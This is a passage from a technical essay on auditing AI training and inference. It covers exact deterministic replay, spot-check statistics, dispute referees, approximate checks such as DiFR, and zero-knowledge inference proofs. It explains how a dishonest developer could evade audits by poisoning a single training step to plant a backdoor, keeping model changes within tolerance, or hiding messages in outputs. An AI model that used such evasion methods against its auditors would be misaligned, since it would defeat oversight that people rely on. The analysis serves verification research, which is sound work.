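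This only works if every kind of chip does the same arithmetic. Gensyn's library of operations, RepOps, therefore adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip and calculates a × b + c by rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them, so RepOps makes every chip treat them as zero. NVIDIA GPUs divide by a whole number by multiplying by its reciprocal, which can round differently from true division on a CPU. The training and replay programs therefore both multiply by the reciprocal when they calculate averages.

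Random numbers also vary between chips, because each maker supplies its own generator and the same seed gives a different stream on each. RepOps avoids this by calculating each number directly from the seed and a position, which is the safer design described for stochastic rounding.

The order of the training text must also be independent of the cluster. With an ordinary data loader, changing the number of GPUs changes the order of the batches. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining one long sequence of text before dividing it among the GPUs. Seeded generators choose which source supplies the next document (web pages, code, mathematics and so on), shuffle the files within each source, and shuffle the documents within each file. The software joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. On 48 GPUs, window 150 goes to GPU 6, because 150 divided by 48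 leaves a remainder of 6. On 32 GPUs it would go to GPU 22, but the training step would still use the same windows.

In the main part of the run, each step covered about 4.7 million tokens, and each GPU worked through six small batches. A single machine repeats such a step as follows:

1. It loads the training state, calculates the gradients for the six batches that GPU 0 handled, and adds them up.
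2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first server, adding each GPU's total to the server's total in numerical order.
3. It repeats this for the other five servers and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the cluster did: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
4. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

The machine combines two server totals as soon as it has both and moves idle totals to disk, so it never has to keep 48 sets of gradients in memory. The main drawback of using one machine is therefore that it takes longer. At the speed RepOps reached on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step that took the cluster 28 seconds.

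Engineering problems split the training run into seven segments. Each restarted from a checkpoint and repeated some earlier steps, so the team could compare the new hashes with the old ones. This partly tested the run's repeatability on the original cluster, but repeating steps on an outsider's laptop is a harder test.

### The cost of the guarantee

Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by running the same model design in ordinary PyTorch. Utilisation in the table is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. None of these figures include hashing.

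| Software | Tokens per second, one server | Utilisation | Tokens per second, six servers | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit (used for OPEN-1B) | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

OPEN-1B's software was thus 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap was smaller on six servers because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more, so a better network would probably widen it. With the same 16-bit format, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one server. Hashing took another six seconds per step, about a fifth of the time on six servers. Including hashing, the released run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

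They used 8-bit numbers for most of the large calculations to recover some of the lost speed, but that changed the model. Over 400 billion tokens, its training loss drifted about 0.2 from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, compared with a final loss of about 2.6.

Across ten tests, OPEN-1B averages 25.4 and OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text, averages 31.9. On trivia questions, they score 30.0 and 50.1. OPEN-1B does better on one set of science questions, scoring 36.2 against 26.1. On the broad knowledge test MMLU, both models score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reproducibility, since the two models also differ in design, data and number format.

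Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps, Gensyn's library, as proprietary. If auditors can get it only in compiled form, they have to use Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's training, and a fault in the library could affect the original run and the replay in exactly the same way. An auditor could write an independent library that follows the same order of operations, but that would take considerable work.

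Auditors also need the same software version as the original run. Gensyn warns users of its inference tool, which uses RepOps kernels, that the current release may not reproduce some results from earlier ones because an update changed the exact output of one kernel. Someone auditing OPEN-1B in 2030 will need a saved copy of the 2026 software.

No independent audit of OPEN-1B seems to have been published yet, and the performance figures come from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in them. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes prediction markets on Gensyn's network in which an AI model decides the outcome and every trade carries a fee. Gensyn markets those decisions as trustworthy because anyone can rerun them.

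### How many steps to check

An auditor who can't replay every step can pick some at random. Call a step false if its recorded result doesn't follow from its recorded starting point and the declared data. If a fraction f of the steps is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f. The probability that k independent checks all miss is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one false step is

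1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For a run of 80,957 steps, this gives the following results:

| False steps | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 300 | 95% |
| 81 (0.1%) | 300 | 26% |
| 81 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 76,910, with no step chosen twice | 95% |

The number of spot checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run if the fraction of falsified steps stays the same. Three hundred checks would find fraud in 1 percent of the steps even if the run had eight million. But spot checks are nearly useless against a developer who falsifies only one step.

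Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *REPLAYAUDIT* that a developer can alter the weights once and then calculate every later step correctly from the altered weights. The final model carries the change, but an auditor who checks individual steps can catch it only by checking the step where it was made. Changing one step could do real harm. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned examples planted a backdoor, and one step in the main part of their run contains 1,152 sequences of text.

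The developer must also commit to the whole record before the auditor picks the steps. Otherwise it could recalculate just those steps honestly.

Checkpoint spacing makes spot checks require more computation. To check step 4,250 of OPEN-1B, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 4,200 and replay 50 steps, unless Gensyn supplies the state in between. A randomly chosen step also requires replaying about 50 steps on average, so 300 random checks mean replaying roughly 15,000 steps, nearly a fifth of the run. The auditor could instead check three whole stretches of 100 steps. This would still have a 95 percent chance of detecting fraud if the 810 false steps were scattered through the run, but only about a 3 percent chance if they were all in one block.

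To catch a single false step, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers cover the run between them. There are about 810 stretches between checkpoints, and each would take one H100 about 26 hours to repeat. The volunteers would have to coordinate, because 810 people who each picked a stretch at random would cover only about 63 percent of the stretches. If a volunteer reports a mismatch, other people can settle it by repeating the step. If a volunteer reports a match, they can't tell whether the volunteer did the work, so at least two unconnected people should check each stretch. Until volunteers have covered the run, its final hash commits Gensyn to one account of the run but doesn't prove that the account is true.

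### Checking a fine-tuning job

Many companies pay a provider to fine-tune an existing model on their own data. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These jobs last hundreds of steps instead of tens of thousands, so replaying one exactly takes much less compute.

In Xia and colleagues' system, the provider commits to a record of every training step, saves a checkpoint of its full training state every few steps, and seals the complete record. The auditor then picks steps at random and replays each one from the checkpoint before it. This requires access to the training data and checkpoints, as well as the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

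Xia and colleagues tested whether honest replays match by repeating 900 training steps on a model with 7 billion parameters, 900 on one with 8 billion and 300 on one with 14 billion. All 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. The largest job used about 64 gigabytes of GPU memory, which a single high-end GPU can provide.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training with full record-keeping took 13.4 percent longer than ordinary training on 512-token texts and 49.9 percent longer on 2,048-token texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from the deterministic kernels. The hashes and other records added less than 1 percent.

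Xia and colleagues also planted three faults in a 100-step job: a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported no change in the weights and the replay found one. The audit stopped there, having replayed 34 steps and taken 145 seconds, or 40 percent of the 363-second training time. Checking a tenth of the steps can therefore take much more than a tenth of the training time, because the auditor also has to load the model and replay the steps leading up to each one it checks.

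To reduce the number of checks, the system ranks steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and weight update sizes are, and puts about 80 percent of the checks in the most unusual 15 percent. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, some steps had used a learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move) four times too high. Targeted checking cut the time needed to find them by 49 percent when there were five such steps and by 67 percent when there were ten. When the fault was five skipped updates, the ranking put none of them near the top, and the audit took 38 percent longer than purely random checking.

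Xia and colleagues calculated the audit sizes in these comparisons from the positions of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest provider that knew the ranking rule could also choose alterations that look ordinary, or it could smooth its reports. Targeted checks are useful for finding mistakes, but an auditor who suspects fraud should make most of the checks at random.

### Settling a disagreement with one calculation

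Suppose a client gives the same training job to two providers and gets back two different models. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with very little computing power can tell which model is wrong. The referee repeats at most one operation, while Srivastava and colleagues' judge has to rerun the training between two checkpoints.

The referee first narrows the dispute to a single training step. The method is much like Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, but the referee compares about 20 checkpoint hashes per round instead of halving the disputed stretch. Between rounds, both providers rerun the stretch still in dispute to produce the next 20 hashes. Four rounds would be enough for a run as long as OPEN-1B's, and the providers would repeat less than 6 percent of the training in total. With 100 checkpoints per round they would repeat about 1 percent, but storing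 the checkpoint weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

Each provider then lists every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the operations differ, the referee checks the model's design to see who is wrong. If the inputs differ, the referee traces the input back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both providers agree. The referee has to redo the operation only if just the outputs differ. For a matrix multiplication, the referee asks for the two matrices, checks them against the listed hashes and multiplies them. Large multiplications can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

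If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the right model. If both are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. If they give the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. The client also pays for the training at least twice.

Paying two providers to run the same program is much cheaper than asking one for a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

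Measurements of an early version of RepOps also look much better than those for OPEN-1B. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 took 67 percent longer than with PyTorch, compared with five to seven times as long for OPEN-1B. However, the RepOps tests used one GPU and 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit formats that developers normally use make PyTorch much faster on recent chips, which probably explains most of the difference.

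### Scaling up to a frontier run

Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, divided into 100,000 equal steps of 5 × 10²¹ operations each. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed, would need about 145 days to repeat one step. A thousand such chips would need about 3.5 hours if they shared the work efficiently.

If a chip rents for $3 an hour, checking one step costs about $10,000 and checking 300 steps costs about $3 million. Those 300 steps are 0.3 percent of the training computation, and checking them would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of catching a fraud that affected 1 percent of the steps. To have the same chance of catching a single false step, the auditor would have to repeat 95 percent of the run, which would cost nearly $1 billion.

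Storage also grows with model size. An OPEN-1B checkpoint holds about 10 bytes per parameter, 2 for the weight and 8 for the running statistics, or 16 gigabytes. The roughly 810 checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest DeepSeek-V4, each checkpoint would take up about 16 terabytes. A thousand of them, one every hundred steps, would take up 16 petabytes. Downloading one checkpoint at 10 gigabits a second would take about as long as repeating a step on a thousand chips.

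With checkpoints that far apart, checking one random step would mean replaying about 50 steps, which would take a thousand chips one week. The auditor would need less compute if the developer regenerated the missing state on its own cluster, as the providers do in Verde. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer's calculation, because the hash of the regenerated state has to match the one already on record for the step before the target. The auditor would then replay only the target step.

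Identical results on every kind of chip would help very little at this scale. At the speed RepOps reached on one server, a single H100 would need about 2.7 years for one step, and a laptop couldn't hold the model. An auditor who has to rent data-centre chips anyway can rent the type the developer used. Training then only needs to be deterministic on that type, which slows it much less than making results identical on every kind of chip.

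OPEN-1B used only data parallelism, with the stored model spread across the GPUs in each server. Frontier developers also split matrices and experts among chips, and nobody seems to have published an exact replay of such a run on a much smaller cluster. A replay would have to group the terms of every sum as the original run did, and if that run was asynchronous, the replay would also need its event tape.

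Whether the computing-power premise holds therefore depends on what the outsider wants to check. It is false for fine-tuning jobs and small models, because one GPU is enough to check them, and for individual chatbot replies. The average request described earlier takes about 444 trillion operations, which is roughly a second's work for one chip at the speed assumed here, although an auditor would need several chips to hold a frontier model.

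A university group with a few machines couldn't repeat even one step of a frontier training run in a reasonable time. It could still act as referee if someone with more computers disputed a step. A government institute or a large auditing firm could afford to rent a thousand chips, which would let it catch widespread cheating if the developer trains deterministically and supplies the data and checkpoints. Neither could rule out a single poisoned step without repeating nearly the whole run.

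## How much do approximate checks miss?

An auditor can't always reproduce an output bit for bit, for example because the provider used a different type of chip or didn't log its batch sizes. The auditor can instead recompute the output and accept the original if the two are close enough. These checks reliably catch a provider that swaps its model for a much smaller one. But they miss some smaller changes, and a dishonest provider could deliberately keep its changes within the tolerance.

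### Predicting the provider's tokens

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents two such checks for inference. The name is short for "divergence from reference", where the reference is a copy of the model that the auditor trusts.

Token-DiFR needs only the text of the reply and the seed. Many serving programs choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. The temperature multiplies these random numbers, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. An auditor with the same weights, seed and settings can add the same random numbers and will usually get the same token. The auditor runs the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

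If the tokens differ, the check measures by how much:

gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the auditor calculates totals of 5.02 for "red" and 5.00 for "blue", and the provider sent "blue". Rounding can easily explain the gap of 0.02. If "blue" totaled 2.00, the gap would be 3.02, and a different model or setting would be a more likely explanation. The auditor caps very large gaps so that one odd token can't dominate the average, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

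The check needs many tokens because a slightly altered service often still matches the reference on more than 95 percent of them, compared with more than 98 percent in honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or split across four. The altered runs used weights compressed to 4 bits, stored intermediate results in an 8-bit format, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The table gives detection scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The scores cover only thresholds at which the check wrongly flags at most 1 percent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the check separated all the altered batches from the honest ones.

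| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit stored results | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. That figure averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no auditor would accept. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the check needs about 1,000 tokens. Even 1 percent is a high error rate for accusations of fraud, since an auditor who tested 500 honest services once each would wrongly flag about five.

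The check missed the temperature change completely, even with 10,000 tokens. For this model, the two types of GPU differed enough to hide such a small change. When the auditor used the provider's GPU type and software, and split the work across chips in the same way, the check caught every alteration within a few thousand tokens. An auditor can therefore shrink the margin considerably by copying the provider's setup, even without matching its results bit for bit.

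A simpler statistic, the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens in the reply, did detect the change of temperature and needs no seed. But it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect compression, and a provider that knows about the test can easily defeat it.

Somebody also has to decide which runs count as honest, because measuring the differences between runs doesn't settle which ones a provider should be allowed to introduce. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary results from the Hugging Face Transformers program differed from those of vLLM about as much as results with 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group, because a tolerance wide enough to include them would also have accepted runs with 8-bit storage.

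The same problem came up when the team tested five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B to the public, using about 500,000 tokens from each. The team switched off random sampling, so it didn't need the companies' seeds. Two services were close to what they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the company questions, not proof that it cheated.

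### Fingerprints of internal values

Activation-DiFR compares values inside the model instead of the text. For each token, a model computes a list of several thousand internal values, too many to send with every reply. The provider therefore multiplies the list by a random matrix and sends the resulting short list, which had 1 to 64 numbers in the paper's experiments. The auditor computes a short list the same way from the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the long lists are far apart, the short ones usually are too.

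Internal values differ slightly even when the chosen tokens match, so checking these values gives much more evidence per token than checking the tokens alone. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with at most 1 percent false alarms, and about 16 were enough for 8-bit storage. The fingerprints of these values also took 25 to 75 percent less data than an earlier scheme.

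Matching fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, because the fingerprints contain no information about how the provider chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks where the stakes are high.

Like exact replay, both checks require the model's weights. Customers can therefore test companies that host open models, and a developer can test its own servers, but outsiders can't test a closed model without the developer's help.

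### Random audits of a closed model

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, try to check a closed model without giving the auditor its weights:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. While answering each request, the provider records the scores behind every choice of token or expert. It returns a hash of this record with the reply.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof only after the reply has arrived.
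4. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model, forces it to make the same choices as before, and proves how far apart the two sets of scores are.

Forcing the same choices stops one changed token from making the two runs diverge, as in the MIRI recomputation study.

Among other distances, the paper uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the service gives "red" 0.60 and "blue" 0.40, and the full-precision model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was above 0.1 for 0.017 percent of tokens when the provider ran the advertised 16-bit version, 1.7 percent when it used 8-bit arithmetic, and 11 percent when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

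The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. At the chosen thresholds, the check flagged 42 to 99 percent of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of those answered with 8-bit arithmetic. A single audited request is therefore poor evidence of whether 8-bit arithmetic was used, and the auditor has to check many.

In the paper's main example, a provider alters 10 percent of its requests and the check catches 1 percent of the altered ones. Each randomly audited request then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. This is the spot-check formula from the audits of training steps, with 0.001 as the fraction, so the number of audits needed for 95 percent confidence is

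N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

That would be a tiny share of the traffic of a service that answers billions of requests a day.

This example assumes that the check never flags an honest request, which would let the auditor reject a provider after one flag. For actual use, Guo and colleagues propose rejecting a provider only if it gets at least four flags in 3,000 requests. The provider in the example would get three flags a day on average, so the auditor would catch it on only about 35 percent of days. To catch it with 95 percent confidence, the auditor would need about a week, or 21,000 audited requests.

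The weakest part of the argument is the false-alarm rate, which Guo and colleagues put below 1 in 100,000 per request. The check flagged none of their few thousand honest requests, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. Zero false alarms in 3,000 requests shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. At 1 in 1,000, an honest provider would also get three flags a day, and the auditor couldn't tell it from the dishonest one. A regulator would want a far larger trial before punishing a provider on this evidence.

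Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least a tenth of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. The guarantee wouldn't cover a provider that altered a handful of replies for some other reason. The recording slowed the service by 1 percent or less, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. The proofs came from a protected area of a processor that certifies which program it ran, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

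### Earlier checks on training

Approximate checks on training have performed worse. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed the scheme described earlier, in which a verifier repeats the training and accepts weights close to the saved ones, so that a trainer can show it did the computation behind a model. The paper treats a forgery as dishonest if it takes less computation than producing the original record did.

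To save effort, the verifier checked the largest weight changes first, on the assumption that a forger who stitched together unrelated records would leave a large jump. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that some forged records passed these checks and took less computation to produce than honest training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, a way to check which data produced a model. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance and hands over its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier repeats some stretches of training and also tests for memorization. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than other text, so a checkpoint should predict a document unusually well if the trainer used it just before that checkpoint. In the paper's experiments,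 these tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

The memory test works only for documents on the trainer's list. If the trainer secretly adds a document, the verifier has to notice its effect when repeating a stretch of training, where a small addition can look like rounding error. The verifier also sees the weights and data, which many developers would refuse to show.

Newer schemes deal with tolerance and disclosure separately. The deterministic methods of Srivastava, Arun, Xia and their colleagues remove the tolerance, so a verifier can compare hashes instead of distances. Other researchers avoid disclosure by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check a calculation without seeing its private numbers.

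### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each reply, it then proves that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

An old trick for checking matrix multiplication shows how a verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, because r is only one column wide. For example:

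```
A = |1 2|   B = |5 6|   C = |19 22|   r = |2|
    |3 4|       |7 8|       |43 50|       |3|

B × r = (28, 38)     A × (28, 38) = (104, 236)     C × r = (104, 236)
```

If the provider had changed the 19 to 20, the last result would be (106, 236), and the test would fail. A false C can pass only if r happens to be one of the few columns for which the error cancels out. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random tests that cover the whole model, and they can hide the private numbers from the verifier.

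The test compares two results from different sequences of additions. In floating-point arithmetic, these would usually differ slightly even if the provider were honest, so the verifier would again need a tolerance. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding decision in advance.

Integers also cause a problem, because proof systems do arithmetic that starts again from zero at a large prime, much like a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, 15 and 2 are the same, so a false equation can look true. Solberg's prime is about 2.13 billion, and a single sum in a language model can reach a quarter of that. The system therefore also has to prove that every intermediate number stays within safe limits.

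These proofs have recently become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's speed at about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

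| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with inference | 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
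| Tokens covered by default | One | The whole reply |

The two proving costs aren't directly comparable because Anthropic compared FlashProve with the GPU time that vLLM needs to process the same text, while Solberg used a specially written integer engine as the baseline. Solberg puts the cost of proving one 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is cheap for auditing a few thousand requests but expensive for proving every reply from a popular chatbot.

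Only FlashProve is zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's internal numbers, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. FlashProve also doesn't cover random sampling, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a test of 512 tokens, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. One step of OPEN-1B's training used roughly 9,000 times as many tokens as that test, and the run had more than 80,000 steps.

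### An exact proof of a slightly different model

An exact proof about an integer model doesn't cover the floating-point model that most providers actually serve. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a comparison of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point engine with the first choices of FlashProve's integer model. No reply matched at every token. A provider therefore couldn't have obtained exact proofs for those replies afterwards, though the mismatches don't suggest that anybody swapped the model.

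One answer is to serve the integer model to everyone. Auditors and users would then get the same model, so the substitution premise wouldn't apply, but that model would be slightly weaker. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86 percent of positions and was slightly worse at predicting text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Solberg's engine generated text about as fast as an 8-bit floating-point engine when handling one conversation, and 79 percent as fast when handling 32 at once.

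The other answer is to bring back the tolerance. FlashProve has an optional rule that accepts tokens other than the integer model's first choice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) goes further and checks random pieces of an ordinary floating-point run to prove that it stayed within stated rounding limits. Although the proof is mathematically sound, at the default settings it guarantees only that less than half of the computation, weighted by the work each part takes, was outside those limits. Lowering that bound to a tenth requires 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

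### How much the margin matters

The table compares a tolerance with exact replay, based on Guo and colleagues' detection rates. It shows how many random audits would give a 95 percent chance of at least one detection, assuming no false alarms. The middle columns use the 1 percent rate from the worked example and the 42 percent rate for the hardest case of a swapped model. The 1 percent rate is slightly below the lowest rate in the paper's main results for 8-bit arithmetic.

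| Share of requests altered | Check catches 1% of them | Check catches 42% of them | Exact replay catches all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 70 | 29 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 710 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 3 million | 71,000 | 30,000 |

Exact replay can detect a swapped model with less than half as many audits as approximate checks need, which hardly justifies making a whole service deterministic. It can detect mild compression of the model with about a hundredth as many. But even with exact replay, an auditor who samples at random will probably miss a provider that alters one request in 10,000 unless the sample is very large.

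More audits don't help if a provider keeps its changes within the range of honest variation, because the auditor can't distinguish altered requests from honest ones. The MIRI recomputation study calls this margin plausible deniability. The margin is small for any one token, but a large service produces billions of tokens a day, so the total can be large.

Whether the margin matters depends on the audit's purpose. It matters little to a customer checking whether a hosting company runs the model it advertises, because a change too small to detect usually saves the company little and barely affects the replies. Developers looking for faults in their own servers don't need exactness either. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and went unnoticed for weeks. A routine approximate check could probably have caught a fault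 that size much sooner.

An approximate check may not be enough for an evaluator who wants to confirm that the public is getting the model it tested. The check will detect a different model, but a developer could change how a model behaves on a few topics while barely changing its scores on most other text. A commitment to the weights is a better test because changing a single weight changes the hash. The evaluator still needs evidence that the public service uses those weights, which a proof or an exact replay can provide.

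Exact checks are also worthwhile when an auditor suspects that a provider is hiding messages in its outputs or running unreported work, since either could stay within an approximate check's tolerance. They are similarly useful for detecting a poisoned training step, whose effect on the weights may be no larger than rounding error, and for settling disputes between parties who distrust each other and would argue over any tolerance. In less hostile cases, an auditor can screen a large sample approximately, then demand an exact replay of the flagged requests and a few others chosen at random.

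## Full observability and the protection of secrets

Exact checks need a record of what went into a computation. A demand for "full observability" might also require the developer to store every number the model computes on the way to its answer. A repeatable system makes that unnecessary, because the developer can recompute those numbers on request. Even the smaller record contains users' private messages and the developer's most valuable secrets, so outsiders need a way to check it without reading it.

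### Storing internal numbers or recomputing them

Take a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 values for every token, at 2 bytes a value:

100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes per token

For a trillion tokens, the layer outputs take up about 3.3 exabytes (3.3 billion gigabytes). The tokens themselves take up about 4 terabytes, because 4 bytes are enough to identify each one. The layer outputs therefore need about 800,000 times as much space as the text, and they are only some of the numbers that a model computes.

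Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that generates 200 million tokens a second, or a trillion tokens in 83 minutes. They put the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500. One drive could hold the trillion tokens, but the layer outputs from the same period would fill 117,000 drives costing about €59 million.

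If the computation is repeatable, the developer can store the tokens and recompute the rest. For a request with 6,000 tokens of prompt and reply, the stored tokens take up 24 kilobytes, from which the hypothetical model can regenerate about 20 gigabytes of layer outputs. The developer then needs to recompute only the internal states that somebody wants to inspect. But a replay cannot regenerate unrecorded settings or anything that came from outside the computation, such as a user's prompt.

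Recomputing is also safer, because logged internal numbers can reveal the weights. For a matrix with 16,384 inputs, about 16,384 independent cases are enough to work out the weights, apart from rounding errors, and three requests of 6,000 tokens could supply that many. Anyone who stole even a small part of a complete log could therefore reconstruct the model.

### What a replay record has to contain

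Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a handbook on testing and serving language models, distinguishes a manifest from a replay bundle. The manifest identifies the model, software, hardware, settings and scoring method, and gives hashes of the prompts and outputs. It is enough to audit a result and run the test again under the same conditions. The replay bundle adds what an exact replay may need: the prompts themselves, the order in which requests arrived, the batches, any stored results the server reused, the random states and a copy of the software environment.

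Omitting even small software details matters because they can affect a model's output. When Verma changed only the software that computes attention, within a single serving program, the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Researchers often don't even name the serving program. Verma cites a survey of papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines, and among those that released no code, only about 36 percent named it.

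Verma recommends writing the manifest before the run starts, because one reconstructed later may omit the setting that mattered. It should also give fixed version numbers, since a label such as "main" refers to the newest version, which may have changed by the time an auditor looks.

The items in a replay record differ greatly in what they could expose:

| Item | What an exact replay needs | What it could expose |
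|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version and number format | The developer's most valuable trade secret |
| Prompts and replies | The full text, including the developer's hidden instructions | Users' private data and the developer's methods |
| Software | The serving program, kernels, compiler and drivers | In-house optimisations, or nothing if the software is public |
| Hardware layout | The type and number of chips, and how they divide the model | Clues to the model's size and running costs |
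| Batch context | The size of each batch, and sometimes its contents | Traffic levels, and sometimes other users' messages |
| Random state | The seed or the generator's full state | Almost nothing by itself |

A manifest with hashes instead of the text is fairly safe to give to an auditor, but the weights and the replay bundle are not.

How much an auditor needs to know about the rest of a batch to check one reply depends on the model. In the MIRI recomputation study, the other requests in a batch affected a result only through their number. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes mixture-of-experts models in which the choice of expert for one request can depend on the others in the batch. The auditor then has to rerun the whole batch, so checking one reply in a batch of 64 would require the messages of 63 other users.

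### Commitments to text that somebody could guess

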